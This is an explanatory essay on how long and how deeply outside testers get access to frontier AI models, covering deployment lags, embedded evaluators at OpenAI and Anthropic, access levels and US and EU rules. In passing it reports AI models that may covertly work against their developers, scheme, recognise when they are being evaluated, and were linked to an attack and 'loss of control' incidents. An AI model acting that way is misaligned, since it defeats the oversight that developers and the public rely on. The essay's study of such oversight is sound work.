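Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a rule with no fixed number of days, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. The AI Futures Project has suggested a lag of nine months.

| Rule | Length | What the company can't do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 11 November | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing |
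| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Use a much more capable model to advance later ones |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Use a new frontier model for research on more capable models |
| AI Futures Project's lag | 9 months | Use newer models for AI research |
| Brinton's rule | Until public release | Use the model for internal research |

Only the 11 November proposal directly protects time for testing. Amodei's wait restricts research, so by itself it wouldn't stop a company from selling the model on the first day. His outline deals with release separately, through mandatory tests. Brinton's rule could make testing worse, since a company eager to use a model in its own research would have to launch it first. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns of the opposite mistake, delaying public release while development and internal use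 continue.

Waits of 14 or 60 days would probably delay AI development by weeks or months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Gould and Bostock regard this as a weakness because Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but short delays are an advantage for someone who mainly wants time for tests.

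A company that waits alone still hurts its chances in the race. In Gan's race model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If one of three equal labs lost 126 days, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 27%; if it lost 37 days, to about 31%. If all three waited, their chances would stay equal. Combining two models is crude, but it shows why Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait for itself and want a law to require 60 days.

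A wait that a company imposes on itself is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety work. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, since outsiders saw neither the original date nor the plan behind it. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay credible, but it doesn't let anyone check the 14 days.

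An alternative to a deployment lag is a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better, and describes a combination of the two as ideal. A cap could make releases less frequent, but it wouldn't guarantee testers any days with a particular model.

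### Testers inside the company

Even a longer testing window just before release comes too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. One of the models involved was never meant for release, so it might never have had a final test. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use, which an outsider can't learn just by sending requests to the model.

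Apollo wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subversion (working covertly against their developer), whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

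Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

A launch date is much less likely to disrupt testing when access lasts four months rather than three days. If OpenAI brings a release forward, Apollo can continue its work. But OpenAI still decides when to release a model and can do so before Apollo has finished.

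The terms also restrict what the public will learn. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

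These terms are better than those of a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a computer that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

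Critics say the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

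The approved list is probably the most damaging restriction. An assessor can request only the documents it knows about, and employees are often the ones who would mention them. At OpenAI in July, the group that handled the break-in at the shared service missed the agents' message board, although other staff had already seen it. An assessor who could speak only to the people in charge would have missed it too.

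Arrangements with individual companies don't bind their competitors. Apollo Research notes that evaluators can pool expertise on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) only if outside assessment becomes normal across developers. METR's periodic risk assessments come closer to this. Each company that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. The assessments aren't tied to releases, so a launch can't shorten them. But participants approved which private facts METR could disclose, and any company can decline to take part.

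### Whether evaluators can be independent

An evaluator that needs a company's permission, and perhaps its money, has reasons to avoid offending it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

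Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the financial conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still control access, and the work would be limited to what donors will pay for.

Employees may also worry about contact with evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would limit what an embedded evaluator could learn from them.

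Every leading developer could pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing the evaluators. A company then couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and its rivals would also have to pay for testing. Amodei's outline compares embedded evaluators to bank supervision, which suggests a similar arrangement. The weak point would be the public body, which would need enough experts to choose well.

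### Defining what testers can see

"External testing" can mean two days of sending questions to a model or a month with its files. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels so that companies, testers and governments can be more specific:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
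|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including to activations and further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

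Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, but a grey-box tester can read the probability from a single run. This works less well for long agent tasks, where the danger may depend on hundreds of steps. Apollo Research (2026) also wants white-box access to deal with evaluation awareness.

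The levels make it harder to present a weak test as a thorough one. If a system card lists "AL1, three days", customers can compare that with a competitor's card. But the levels are only descriptions, and a company in a hurry could call a large release a minor update. The levels would affect competition only if a law or a large customer required a particular one.

Giving testers more access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or use a version without safeguards to attack someone. Testers who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. According to CNA, companies share this concern about know-how.

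Other industries have ways to reduce the risk of exposing secrets to outsiders, including temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and logs of what each visitor opened. An interface can also let testers run some white-box methods without giving them the model's files. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss similar safeguards for remote testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer learns the questions in a private test, later scores may be meaningless.

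These measures answer most of the security objection, but they take staff time, and some of the technical tools are still too slow for large models. Security also conflicts with independence, because companies see outside testers they already know well as the safest.

Access doesn't guarantee a useful result either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and publish nothing that a reader could check. Apollo's agreement partly addresses this by starting from claims that could be shown to be false. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Finding no attempts would prove less, because rare ones could fall outside the sessions Apollo examined. Apollo therefore needs to report how many sessions it searched and what it couldn't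 see.

### Rules that apply to several companies

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a minimum testing window. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, likewise says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days.

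The code evidently hasn't made 20 business days of access normal for outside testers. METR's access to GPT-5 began on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, and miclchen found no recent model with a longer access window. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

The code's wording may be part of the reason, since "appropriate" for "most" risks leaves room for exceptions. The code requires "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. It allows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On that reading, a company could satisfy the code with black-box access. The code also applies only to companies that sign it.

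American states have concentrated on disclosure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills. Disclosure can reduce one competitive pressure, the suspicion that rivals are cutting back on testing, but only if companies have to publish how long testers had and what they could see, rather than just a general description of risk policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. He suspects that an unwilling company could game required reports without much difficulty.

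States can also act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control" and of a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety. If the state wins, other developers will have a reason to test more carefully. But a court case takes far longer than a release cycle, so the suit will probably have little effect on the next launch.

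The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026, covers the most direct competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed it. NPR reports that they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and that the accord indicated there would be no government regulation for now. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a company can regard a narrow assessment as compliance.

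Amodei welcomed the voluntary accord but argued that one company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and regulators to have the power to block a release, a training run or internal use.

Such a law might have the same scope as an earlier Anthropic framework, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework would require them to hire an independent evaluator within six months. Of all these arrangements, a law of this kind would do the most to protect testing, because no American company above the threshold could gain by refusing it. The law is still a proposal,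 and its effect would depend on whether the regulator was willing to block a popular product and whether Congress set a minimum testing time.

### Rivals abroad

A US law would not cover developers in other countries. InfoCom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States can accept shorter delays. To protect the US lead, he would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres.

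The objection is stronger when the delay is longer. By Gould and Bostock's estimates, a 60-day wait would set a company back about four months, which could use up a small lead, while a 14-day wait would set it back about five weeks. The European code's 20 business days are about 28 calendar days, and a company that tests during training may be able to complete much of that period before the model is finished. The objection is much stronger against rules meant to slow AI development than against rules meant to give testers a few weeks.

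Rules on sales can also reach foreign companies. If a country requires a minimum testing period for every model sold there, a Chinese developer that wants customers there has to meet it too. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download without buying, or for models a company uses only internally.
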